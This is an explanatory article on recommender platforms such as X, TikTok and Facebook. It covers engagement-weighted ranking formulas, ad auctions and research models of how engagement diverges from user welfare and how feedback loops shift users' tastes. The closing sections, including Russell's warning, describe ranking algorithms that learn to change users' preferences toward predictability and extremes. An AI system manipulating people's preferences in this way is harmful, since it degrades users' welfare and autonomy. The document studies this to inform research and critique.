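# Recommender platforms as misaligned systems of algorithm, users and advertisers

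## How a ranked feed works and who takes part in it

A recommender platform is an online service, such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter), that uses software to choose separately for each user which posts or videos to show and in what order. This software is called the recommender, while the platform includes the recommender, the interface, the business rules and the company that runs them. Most large platforms rank content mainly by the engagement they expect it to get, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Most also earn their money by selling advertisers a place among the posts.

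Researchers have argued for years over whether this arrangement serves the people who use it. Some treat it as a problem of alignment, which in AI research means making a system do what its designers and users intend, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to recommenders. Its 22 authors are an unusual group that includes academics and staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. A platform is harder to align than a single piece of software because several parties with different aims act through it and adapt to one another.

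Ranked feeds are newer than social media. In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from the accounts they followed and at first had no button for sharing them. Resharing buttons later let posts spread from person to person. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok, which launched that year, went furthest, choosing the videos on its main page almost entirely by prediction, regardless of whom the user follows. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, traces this shift in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Ranked feeds are usually compared with the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without prediction. Order matters even when the user has chosen every source, because few people read to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the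 posts in their feeds.

### The four parties

Users give the platform their attention and a record of how they react to what they see. Most pay nothing, and they get news, entertainment and contact with people they know. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds, and skips half of them. TikTok would have a record of that person's reactions to more than half a million videos.

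Creators, meaning anyone who posts something the recommender can show, supply the content. They range from teenagers with phones to newspapers and members of parliament. They get an audience, which some turn into income or votes. The more a platform relies on prediction, the less a creator's existing followers matter. Each post has to find a new audience, so reach varies unpredictably from one post to the next. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video gets, on average, 64 times as many views as its median video.

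Advertisers pay for the chance to appear in front of people who are likely to respond. The company builds and funds the service, and it alone sets the rules for users, creators and advertisers. It keeps the advertising revenue or shares part of it with creators. Stray and colleagues also count non-users as stakeholders, because a feed can affect people who never open it, for instance by changing how their neighbours vote.

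### From a few thousand posts to 35

X is the best platform for following a single feed request because it has published more of its recommender system than its rivals have. Twitter released the outline and the scoring weights in 2023. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) notes that no major platform had published such a formula before. In January 2026 X released the code of a rebuilt system, and in August it released the weights that system runs on. Outsiders still cannot rerun a real person's feed because the behavioural data stay private. The outline is much the same on other platforms, and Narayanan thinks the similarities between their recommenders overwhelm the differences.

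When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform would take far too long. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, one component holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another searches all other posts. It represents the user and their recent behaviour as a long list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the August code, reports that a few thousand candidates are scored, 50 are kept, and 35 reach the screen. The 15 spare posts replace any that a late check for spam or violence removes.

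Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, uses the user's history to estimate how likely they are to take various actions on each candidate post. X's documentation from May 2026 lists 15 such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The August code has about sixty predicted quantities, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. Roughly, the model predicts a user's reaction from how similar people have reacted to similar posts. It is often wrong about individuals. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok. Across millions of users, though, the predictions are good enough to identify which posts will do well.

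The system then has to turn many probabilities into one number it can sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

**score(user, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, post)**

P(action | user, post) is the predicted probability that this user will take this action on seeing this post, and the sum runs over all the actions. The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at the company choose the weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive weights from the August release, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) adds the negative ones.

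| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights apply to the probabilities of likes and reports, not to the number a post has already received. Many people misread this when the figures came out, dividing 234 by 0.5 and claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to explain the error. Reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so the probability of one is tiny and would have no influence on the score without a very large weight.

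### Three posts and one changed weight

Suppose a user opens X and there are three posts to rank. All three are original posts by people the user follows and who follow the user back. Ana has posted a wedding photo, Ben a guide to fixing a leaking tap, and Cal a jibe at people who vote for the other party. The example uses invented posts and probabilities and counts only four actions, but the weights are X's own.

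| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | P("not interested") | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's photo | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Ben's guide | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.001 | **0.207** | 0.267 |
| Cal's jibe | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.104 | **0.554** |

Ben's score with a reply weight of 5 is (0.5 × 0.06) + (5 × 0.004) + (20 × 0.010) − (43.2 × 0.001), or about 0.207. His guide ranks first because a few people will pass the link on. Ana's photo, which the user is five times as likely to like, comes second, and Cal's jibe is a distant third.

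Now raise the weight on replies from 5 to 20 and leave everything else alone. The order reverses: Cal, Ana, Ben. The model has not changed its estimate of anything the user will do, and the user is the same person with the same tastes. Cal's post takes the top place as soon as the reply weight passes about 9. (The invented probabilities are high by real standards, but dividing them all by ten would leave both orders as they are.)

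In July, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X was giving priority to posts from people who follow each other. For original posts by such people, the August code adds a bonus of 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5. The stated aim was to show people more from accounts they know. But the bonus applies to the predicted reply, so it gives a large boost to friends who start arguments and almost none to friends whose posts nobody answers.

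### Reordering, and the adverts

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that X makes to the order after computing the sum. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, which stops one prolific account from filling the screen. Posts by strangers keep 75%. X can also raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place to find out whether people like it. Finally, X spreads out posts that are too similar. These adjustments change the order less than they might seem to. If Cal posted a second jibe with the same predictions, its score would fall from 0.554 to 0.346, but it would still rank above Ana's photo.

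The platform chooses adverts separately, in an auction held just before the feed appears. It usually ranks them by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted response, then adjusts for quality. Suppose a shoe shop bids $1.00 per click and the platform predicts a 1% chance that the user will click. Showing that advert is worth one cent to the platform. A games company bids only $0.40, but its predicted click rate is 4%, so its advert is worth 1.6 cents and ranks higher. If users often hide the game advert, however, the quality adjustment might subtract a cent from its value, and the shoe shop would win.

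Without such an adjustment, a contest over clicks can reward adverts that disgust most of the people who see them. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of adverts that show earwax or toenail fungus. Click rates on adverts are so low that such an advert counts as a success if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the data does not include the disgust of the other 999.

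The company then places the winning adverts among the posts. On X this can change the order of the posts, because the default procedure separates posts that are safe to put beside an advert from those that are not, and rearranges them so that each advert appears beside suitable posts. Whether advertisers also influence the weights is a larger, disputed question.

### How the objective changed

Early recommenders asked people to rate items. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the Usenet discussion forums in the mid-1990s, had readers rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix used star ratings. Most people did not bother to rate things, so designers turned to what users did anyway, such as clicking. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories from each reader's click history. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform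 staff, describes how "valuable to the user" had come to mean "the user clicked on the headline", which allowed clickbait to spread because it drew clicks without being valuable.

YouTube had the same problem. Until 2012 it ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualized thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time, so a click on a video that the viewer abandoned after ten seconds counted for almost nothing. Around 2010, Facebook instead scored each item with a formula its engineers had set by hand, based on how close the user was to the poster, the type of item (photos scored higher than text) and its age. Machine learning later replaced this formula, and in 2018 Facebook adopted a weighted sum of predicted interactions, the same kind of formula that X uses now.

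Companies rank by engagement, even though it keeps needing repair, because they can measure it for every post within seconds. They care more about other goals, such as revenue or whether users are still there next year, but nobody can measure how showing one particular post affects those. Engagement is also useful to services without adverts, and participants in the Partnership on AI workshop heard that public broadcasters such as the BBC rely on it too.

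People at X still choose the weights in its ranking system and revise them often, although the company wrote in May 2026 that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That claim may be true of the predictions. Mick, a user who read the code release of early December 2026, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a like is 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" is −55.72, the latter's fourth change since August. Mick also found new labels for posts that solicit replies. X says that predicted replies to such a post no longer count towards its score, but Mick could not confirm that the company had switched this on.

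### Terms used in the dispute

Narayanan defines engagement as any score built only from the user's moment-to-moment actions. Engagement-based ranking therefore treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, which economists call revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether a post was worth their time. The two can differ. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an experiment on Twitter in which users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking algorithm had picked for them. User welfare is how well a person's life goes, which neither clicks nor survey answers measure directly.

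A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content that results from personalized selection. The term refers to narrowing over months, as each recommendation shapes the next, so a single feed cannot show whether somebody is in one. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear from people who agree with them. It can form without a recommender, because people choose whom to follow. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes it unclear whether the recommender or the users narrowed the content.

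Affective polarization is the gap between the warmth people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys commonly measure this warmth on a scale from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 60. It differs from disagreement over policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and still detest each other's party.

### If every prediction is accurate

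If the model is perfect, every figure in the table for the three posts is correct, including the user's 3% chance of replying to Cal. The feed then puts Cal's jibe on top, as the formula requires, but something could still be wrong with that ranking.

One explanation for the misalignment is that platforms misread what users want, since a reply to a post shows that the user reacted but not whether they were glad to see it. Another is a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, in which what people see changes how they behave and what creators post, and the algorithm is then trained on the results. A third is that advertising determines what the platform optimises for, because a company that sells attention has a reason to prefer whichever ranking weights produce more of it. Sceptics of all three reply that users' own choices explain most of what critics blame on the recommender, and that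 the ranking itself has little effect.

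## The view that platforms misread what users want

Platforms use people's behavior to infer what they want. Some researchers think this inference is wrong often enough to explain why so many people regret the time they spend on services they chose to open. They also think it would still go wrong if the company cared only about its users and not about money.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest finishes that too, and goes home wishing they had eaten less. The host meant well and observed the guest correctly, but wrongly assumed that somebody who eats more chips wants more chips.

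In their model, the platform's only aim is the user's welfare, but it can observe only behaviour. The model includes no advertising. They also imagine a browser plug-in that reorders a feed purely for the user's benefit. If the plug-in has only past activity to work from, it will rank highest whatever the user engages with, just as the platform did.

### A session with two selves

The model divides the user into two decision-makers. A reflective self looks ahead and compares the feed with whatever else the user could be doing. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. (The paper labels them "system 2" and "system 1", but the argument does not depend on the psychological theory behind those names.) Four quantities describe a session:

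- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- **W** is the outside option, meaning what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

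The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, every further item is worth nothing to it and costs W. The user cannot necessarily leave at that point, though, because the impulsive self keeps going until an item fails to appeal to it. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two parts of the session together gives:

**net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

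**session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It needs to know only roughly what a visit is usually worth, not any of the four quantities. If that value is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1. The user wants ten items, each worth half a unit more than the alternative, so a feed that doesn't tempt the impulsive self has a net value of 5. Now suppose the platform makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

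| p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 19 by the formula, but the user has quit | −4 |

A platform that judged by session length would see steady improvement as sessions grew from 10 items to 15. It would never record the 19-item sessions, because the user would stop using it as soon as p passed 5/6. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, when only p varies, engagement peaks at p = 1 − W/((v − W)/(1 − q) + W), which is 5/6 here. They also prove that the user's net value at the peak is always zero, so a platform that tunes p for engagement ends up with the worst feed the user will still accept.

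### When engagement follows welfare and when it does not

A platform can choose features such as topic, length or style, but it cannot set p directly. Each choice brings some combination of p, q and v that the platform cannot see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach the "content manifold". A change to the ranking moves the feed from one point in this set to another, and the effect on the user depends on the direction of the move.

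If the platform finds better material for the same feed with p at zero, raising q to about 0.909 and v to about 1.509, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11 and net value rises from 5 to 5.6. In the table, raising p to 0.5 also lengthened sessions to 11 items, but net value fell to 4. The platform therefore cannot tell from session length which change it has made.

Moreish content can also be better. Suppose each increase in p adds some value, so that v equals 1.5 + 0.4p. Sessions are as long as in the table, but net value climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, drops to 4.2 at 0.8, and reaches zero just before 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only until p reaches 0.5.

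Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the best feed only because it is more moreish or because it keeps the user wanting more for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control (p = 0). Suppose a person with a leaking tap to fix could watch short videos, each worth 3 (v = 3) with a 50% chance of wanting another (q = 0.5), or a series with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9. They would watch two short videos or ten episodes on average. After subtracting 1 per item for time not spent on the tap, the short videos have a net value of 4 and the series 3, but a platform that maximises engagement will pick the series because it holds the viewer for more items.

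Maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is worth about the same. In a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill, and suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one.

The interface also changes p. Autoplay raises it, because the user no longer has to choose the next video. A page of thumbnails raises it by giving the impulsive self many options. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. Break reminders lower p, and if many people leave a feed at the first reminder, impulse was probably keeping them there.

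Surveys are the more obvious test. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, users probably value the content but find it too hard to stop. Real platforms already have more information than the platform in the model. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual posts. Because few people answer, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and real answers, so the predictions add little information.

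### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (2023), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan, extends the argument to any algorithm trained on human behaviour. Its main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has coped by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty fast and orders large ones, and the owner eats far more than they would like. The manufacturer sells pantries, not snacks, so it gains nothing from the overeating.

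An inversion problem is a task whose goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the data do not record. Solving it requires working backwards from behaviour to the mental state. A submarine crew does something similar with sonar. The crew measures only how long sounds take to return, but can convert those times into distances because physics gives the speed of sound in water at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Platforms have no comparable theory of how wanting something leads to clicking on it, and more data will improve their prediction of the next click without supplying one.

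The best evidence in the article comes from an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. In the United States, Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the auditors accounted for how interesting the user found the posts. In India, the same happened between Hindus and Muslims. Facebook's suggestions of new friends did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think this is because people choose friends deliberately but scroll almost automatically, and quick reactions are more biased towards one's own group. The comparison alone would not establish this explanation, because the two features differ in other ways, but a laboratory experiment supports it: time pressure seemed to increase people's bias.

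Reading an article to the end takes more thought than clicking on it, so content that attracts many clicks but few complete readings may not be what users want. But people react quickly much more often than they act deliberately, so algorithms that learn from behaviour in bulk learn mostly from quick reactions, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out. A platform could give slower actions more weight, but this would only reduce the error, because even the slowest recorded action is partly automatic.

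Small surveys could help platforms learn what users value. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret their Doritos while 18-year-old athletes mostly do not, whoever stocks the pantry could treat the two groups differently without questioning every customer. Adding more goals to a ranking formula is no substitute for this information. If none of the actions X predicts measures what users value, no set of weights on those actions will recover it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no formal method that combines psychology and machine learning to solve the problem, but they point to a partial success in web search. Engineers used eye-tracking to learn that people click on top results partly because they are at the top, and corrected the rankings for it.

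### How hard it is for users to correct the recommender

Users can try to fix the misreading themselves by ignoring things they do not want more of. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) presents large-scale behavioural evidence that people adapt their behaviour to shape their future recommendations. This makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because someone may skip a video they would have enjoyed to avoid being shown many more like it.

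In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead such a user has to look. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract them. Their reflective self decides whether to play a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides how long to listen. The recommender favours whatever gets more listening. If this person listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, they have to refuse the singer more than half the time before calm music gets the recommender more listening.

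A user who refuses the singer gives up something they enjoy. Suppose calm music is worth 1 to them and the singer 0.9. Refusing loses 0.9 now and gains 0.1 in each later round, so it is worthwhile only for a user who looks more than ten rounds ahead. In general, the threshold is the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values. A user with a shorter horizon does best by accepting the singer every time, so the recommender gets no evidence that they wanted anything else. The threshold applies to users whose tastes are too rare, given how everyone else behaves, to change what the recommender offers by default.

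A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 0.05, the threshold in this example falls from ten rounds to six. The user can press the button and still listen to the singer almost half the time, rather than having to give up the singer altogether.

Steering is hardest, and needs the longest horizon, when the two options are nearly equal and each wrong recommendation does little harm, though small losses still add up over thousands of rounds. If the singer were worth only 0.5, the threshold would be two rounds. Shirali also assumes that the recommender knows how each kind of user behaves and correctly interprets a refusal or a press of the button. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reviews earlier research in which TikTok users complained that the app's "Not Interested" button fails to stop unwanted videos.

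Most people never use such controls. On most of the platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, at most a few percent of users had used any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults can greatly affect whether people use a setting. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hides like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people want like counts hidden.

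### Whether the reflective self is the real one

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate, without arguing for it, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. There is a decent case for this, because the reflective self considers the whole evening, including whatever the scrolling displaced, while the impulsive self considers one item. People who add break reminders to their own feeds are also siding with their reflective selves in advance.

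Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept, however, that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, where people have had plenty of practice. Someone who flicks past a worthy documentary may know from long experience that it would bore them, whatever they tell a survey. The smart pantry does not fit the stipulation well either. Its owner had settled on a compromise, eating a small bag of Doritos now and then, and was happier for it. The model of the feed gives the impulsive self's enjoyment no weight. Giving it some weight would shrink the losses in the table, and giving it enough would eliminate them.

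It is also hard to find out what the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, then add in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Survey answers depend on the question, so a company that chooses the question has a large influence on what its users appear to want on reflection. Participants in the 2024 workshop had found that answers differed greatly depending on whether users were asked if a post made them angry or if it would make people angry. On five-point scales, people rarely gave anything below a four. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

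These objections weaken the case for overriding people's choices in the name of their reflective selves more than they weaken the claim that platforms misread behaviour. The person with the leaking tap has no inner conflict, and the platform still serves them the wrong videos. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) likewise models a user who always picks the more valuable of two recommended items, and still treats engagement and utility as separate targets. The user's choice shows which item was better, but not how good that item was or what the user would have made of something the platform never offered. A sceptic can therefore reject the idea of two selves, and fairly resist overriding people's choices, while still accepting that platforms misread behaviour.

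### Whether quitting and return visits can correct the error

In the worked example, the platform gets no warning before the user leaves, partly because there is only one user. Suppose three people see the same feed and differ only in their outside options, which are worth 0.8, 1 and 1.2. As p rises, the person with the best outside option quits at about 0.71, the next at 0.83 and the last at 0.90. Average session length among those who remain keeps growing, but the total number of items the three consume peaks at 37.5 just before the first person leaves and then drops to 25.

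A platform that tracked the total would therefore stop raising p at 0.71. That is much better than continuing until only one user is left, but the three people's combined net value would be 7.5, half of the 15 they would get with p at zero. By counting lost users, the platform limits the damage but still can't tell which feed was best.

Experiments by the platforms suggest that long-term data correct some mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Experiments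 that decide whether to launch a feature usually run for one or two weeks, so they would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

The workshop also produced evidence against the strongest version of this view. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it than users with ranked feeds, and the gap lasted for months or years. If ranking by engagement removed most of the value from people's visits, one would expect the opposite. The ranked feeds also used quality measures and many other inputs, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Still, anyone who thinks ranked feeds leave most users worse off has to explain why people with those feeds are more likely to keep using the service.

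Habit is one possible explanation, and some researchers have tried to separate it from satisfaction. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who work at Meta, think the all-or-nothing quitting in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues is unrealistic. In their own model, each visit raises the chance of another visit in two ways. Impulsive enjoyment gives a boost that fades quickly, and real usefulness gives one that fades slowly:

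**visit rate = μ + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))**

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, the sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each visit. The impulsive and useful boosts have sizes a₁ and a₂ and fade at rates β₁ and β₂. If β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, after one unit of time the impulsive boost has shrunk to 2% of its starting size and the useful one to 37%. With enough visits on record, a statistician can tell the two boosts apart and rank content by the useful one alone.

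Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions and confirm it on simulated users, but have not tested it on real ones. It stops working when the two boosts fade at similar speeds. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) takes a related approach. It models interest as running down with extended use, so a company that wants long-term engagement has its own reasons to suggest a break.

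Both approaches can stop a platform from exhausting its users, but neither can detect a lasting habit that does the user no good. Agarwal and colleagues identify usefulness by how long its effect lasts, and their model excludes long-term addiction. They admit that people may keep returning without meeting their long-term goals, but argue that retention and usefulness are correlated on average. If a user's habit outlasts any benefit, their method would count the habit as usefulness and recommend more of whatever sustains it.

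## The view that the fault lies in the loop between users and algorithm

Some researchers blame the feedback loop between users and the recommender. A platform could correctly identify what its users want at every moment and still serve them badly, because what it shows them may change what they want later. If these researchers are right, better predictions will not solve the problem and could make it worse.

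Kristina Lerman's *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* gives the broadest version of this view. Lerman, of Indiana University, defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between recommenders' predictions of observable behaviour and the human goals those predictions should serve. The misalignment is "functional" because the software works as its designers intended.

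One of the three mechanisms Lerman describes is the bias towards quick reactions, which are more common and more alike than deliberate ones, and so easier for a model to predict. Information overload makes this bias worse, because people with too much to read rely more on mental shortcuts.

Another source of the fault is feedback. The algorithm is trained on people's behaviour and decides what they see, which in turn affects their behaviour. Small early differences can grow with each cycle. Finally, some effects are collective and appear only when millions of people are in the loop. For example, if angry posts get the most predictable reactions everywhere, people may come to think that anger is more common than it is.

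Lerman applies this view to eating disorders. People tend to watch and copy those they admire. A teenager who lingers on pictures of very thin models is reacting quickly and predictably, and the platform responds by showing more of them. Comparing themselves with the models makes the teenager more anxious about their own body, so they linger longer. Lerman cites evidence that short-video platforms show more extreme dieting content to people at risk of eating disorders. This supports the claim that users influence what the feed shows, but it does not establish that the feed made anyone's disorder worse. Lerman accepts that researchers still dispute the causal effect of social media on mental health.

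### Popularity feedback in the MusicLab experiment

Feedback can distort results without any personalization. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download them for free. Some participants saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors to their own copy of the site, or "world", had downloaded each song. The researchers assigned participants at random, so large differences between worlds had to come mostly from who happened to download what first.

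Success became more unequal and unpredictable as the site displayed other people's choices more prominently. In eight worlds the site also sorted the songs by popularity. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) gives figures for four of its experimental runs, in which the top song got 19 to 40 times as many downloads as the least popular song that was downloaded at all.

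Lerman concludes that a song's quality, measured by its popularity among people who could not see the download counts, was a poor guide to its success. Salganik and colleagues conclude more mildly that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible.

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews follow-up studies. One found that a song's ranking on the page added more to the unpredictability than the download counts did. In another, researchers planted false counts. Some songs became popular because they already looked popular, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, but the best songs recovered in the long run. One repeat of the experiment, in a supervised computer lab, found no effect of social influence.

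*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) reports that in a model of the same market, sorting songs by quality leaves little unpredictability even when people can see what is popular. Feedback therefore need not make a platform's results arbitrary, and the ranking rule matters a great deal. The experiment also shows that a loop can change which songs become popular even when nobody's taste in music has changed.

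### The loop as two coupled systems

Whether the recommender also changes individual people is a separate matter, and it helps to write the loop down. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe it as a coupled system, meaning two or more changing parts, each of whose outputs is an input to the others. Each part has an internal state x, an input u and an output y, and w stands for outside disturbances:

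**next state: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))**

**output: y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t))**

The user's state might be their tastes or their patience, and their output is what the platform can record, such as watch time. The recommender's state is its estimate of the user, and its output is the next video. That video becomes the user's input, and the watch time becomes the recommender's next input.

Dean and colleagues give the example of a viewer who gets bored. The viewer's next attention span is half their current one plus the quality of the video, and their watch time is the quality multiplied by the attention span. If every video has a quality of 1, an attention span of 2 stays at 2, and so does watch time. If the platform then shows one dull video with a quality of 0.5, watch time drops to 1 and the attention span to 1.5. The next video has a quality of 1 again, but the viewer watches for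 only 1.5. A recommender that treats the attention span as fixed will underrate this video because of the dull one before it.

Many recommenders treat a person's tastes as fixed, so when the person's behaviour changes, the system can only revise its estimate of those tastes. Dean and colleagues cite a 2023 test that found the assumption of fixed tastes to be false for a common family of recommenders.

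### Five rounds with fixed and moving tastes

Suppose a platform has only football and cookery videos. A new user finishes 60% of the football videos they see and 40% of the cookery videos. The recommender starts by overestimating the football figure at 70%. After each round, it moves its estimate halfway towards the percentage the user finished.

The algorithm also exaggerates users' interests, as rankings do when they favour whatever scores slightly higher. For example, if it estimates a user's interest in football at 50%, half the feed is football. Each extra percentage point in the estimate adds two points of football to the feed, so an estimate of 70% produces a feed that is 90% football.

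In the first version the user's tastes are fixed. In the second, after each round, the percentage of football videos they would finish moves a fifth of the way towards the percentage of football in the feed. If they finish more football, they finish correspondingly less cookery. All the numbers are invented.

| Round | Fixed: taste | Fixed: estimate | Fixed: football in feed | Moving: taste | Moving: estimate | Moving: football in feed |
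|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 65.5 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 71.3 | 73.9 | 69.2 | 88.4 |

When the user's tastes are fixed, football falls from 90% of the feed to 71% because the recommender is correcting its mistake. Someone who studied only the feed might wrongly think the user was losing interest in football.

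When the user's tastes can move, the estimate finishes at 69%, almost where it started. The first guess was wrong about the user at the time, but it now looks right because the user's tastes have changed to fit it. From the second round on, the estimate is never more than five points out, so the recommender predicts fairly well, and by round eight the feed contains only football.

The exaggeration causes most of the harm. If the percentage of football in the feed equalled the estimate, the user's taste would settle at about 63%. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reaches a related result mathematically, for a type of recommender that assumes tastes are fixed when they actually drift towards what users see. The more such a recommender repeats what has worked instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarize users' tastes, although under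 some conditions it still learns those tastes correctly. Facebook (2021) published a model that also assumes a slight drift of this kind, and used it to examine when the drift would lead to more harmful recommendations. These models show what follows if people's tastes drift, but they cannot show how much real people's tastes do.

### Whether a recommender can gain by changing people

The platform in the example benefits from the change in its user's tastes. In round five, the user with changing tastes finishes 68% of all videos, compared with 54% for the user with fixed tastes, because one strong preference is easier to satisfy than two mild ones.

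Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximizes clicks will learn to make people more predictable by changing their preferences. He argued that it will push users towards political extremes because people with extreme views are more predictable. He named the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

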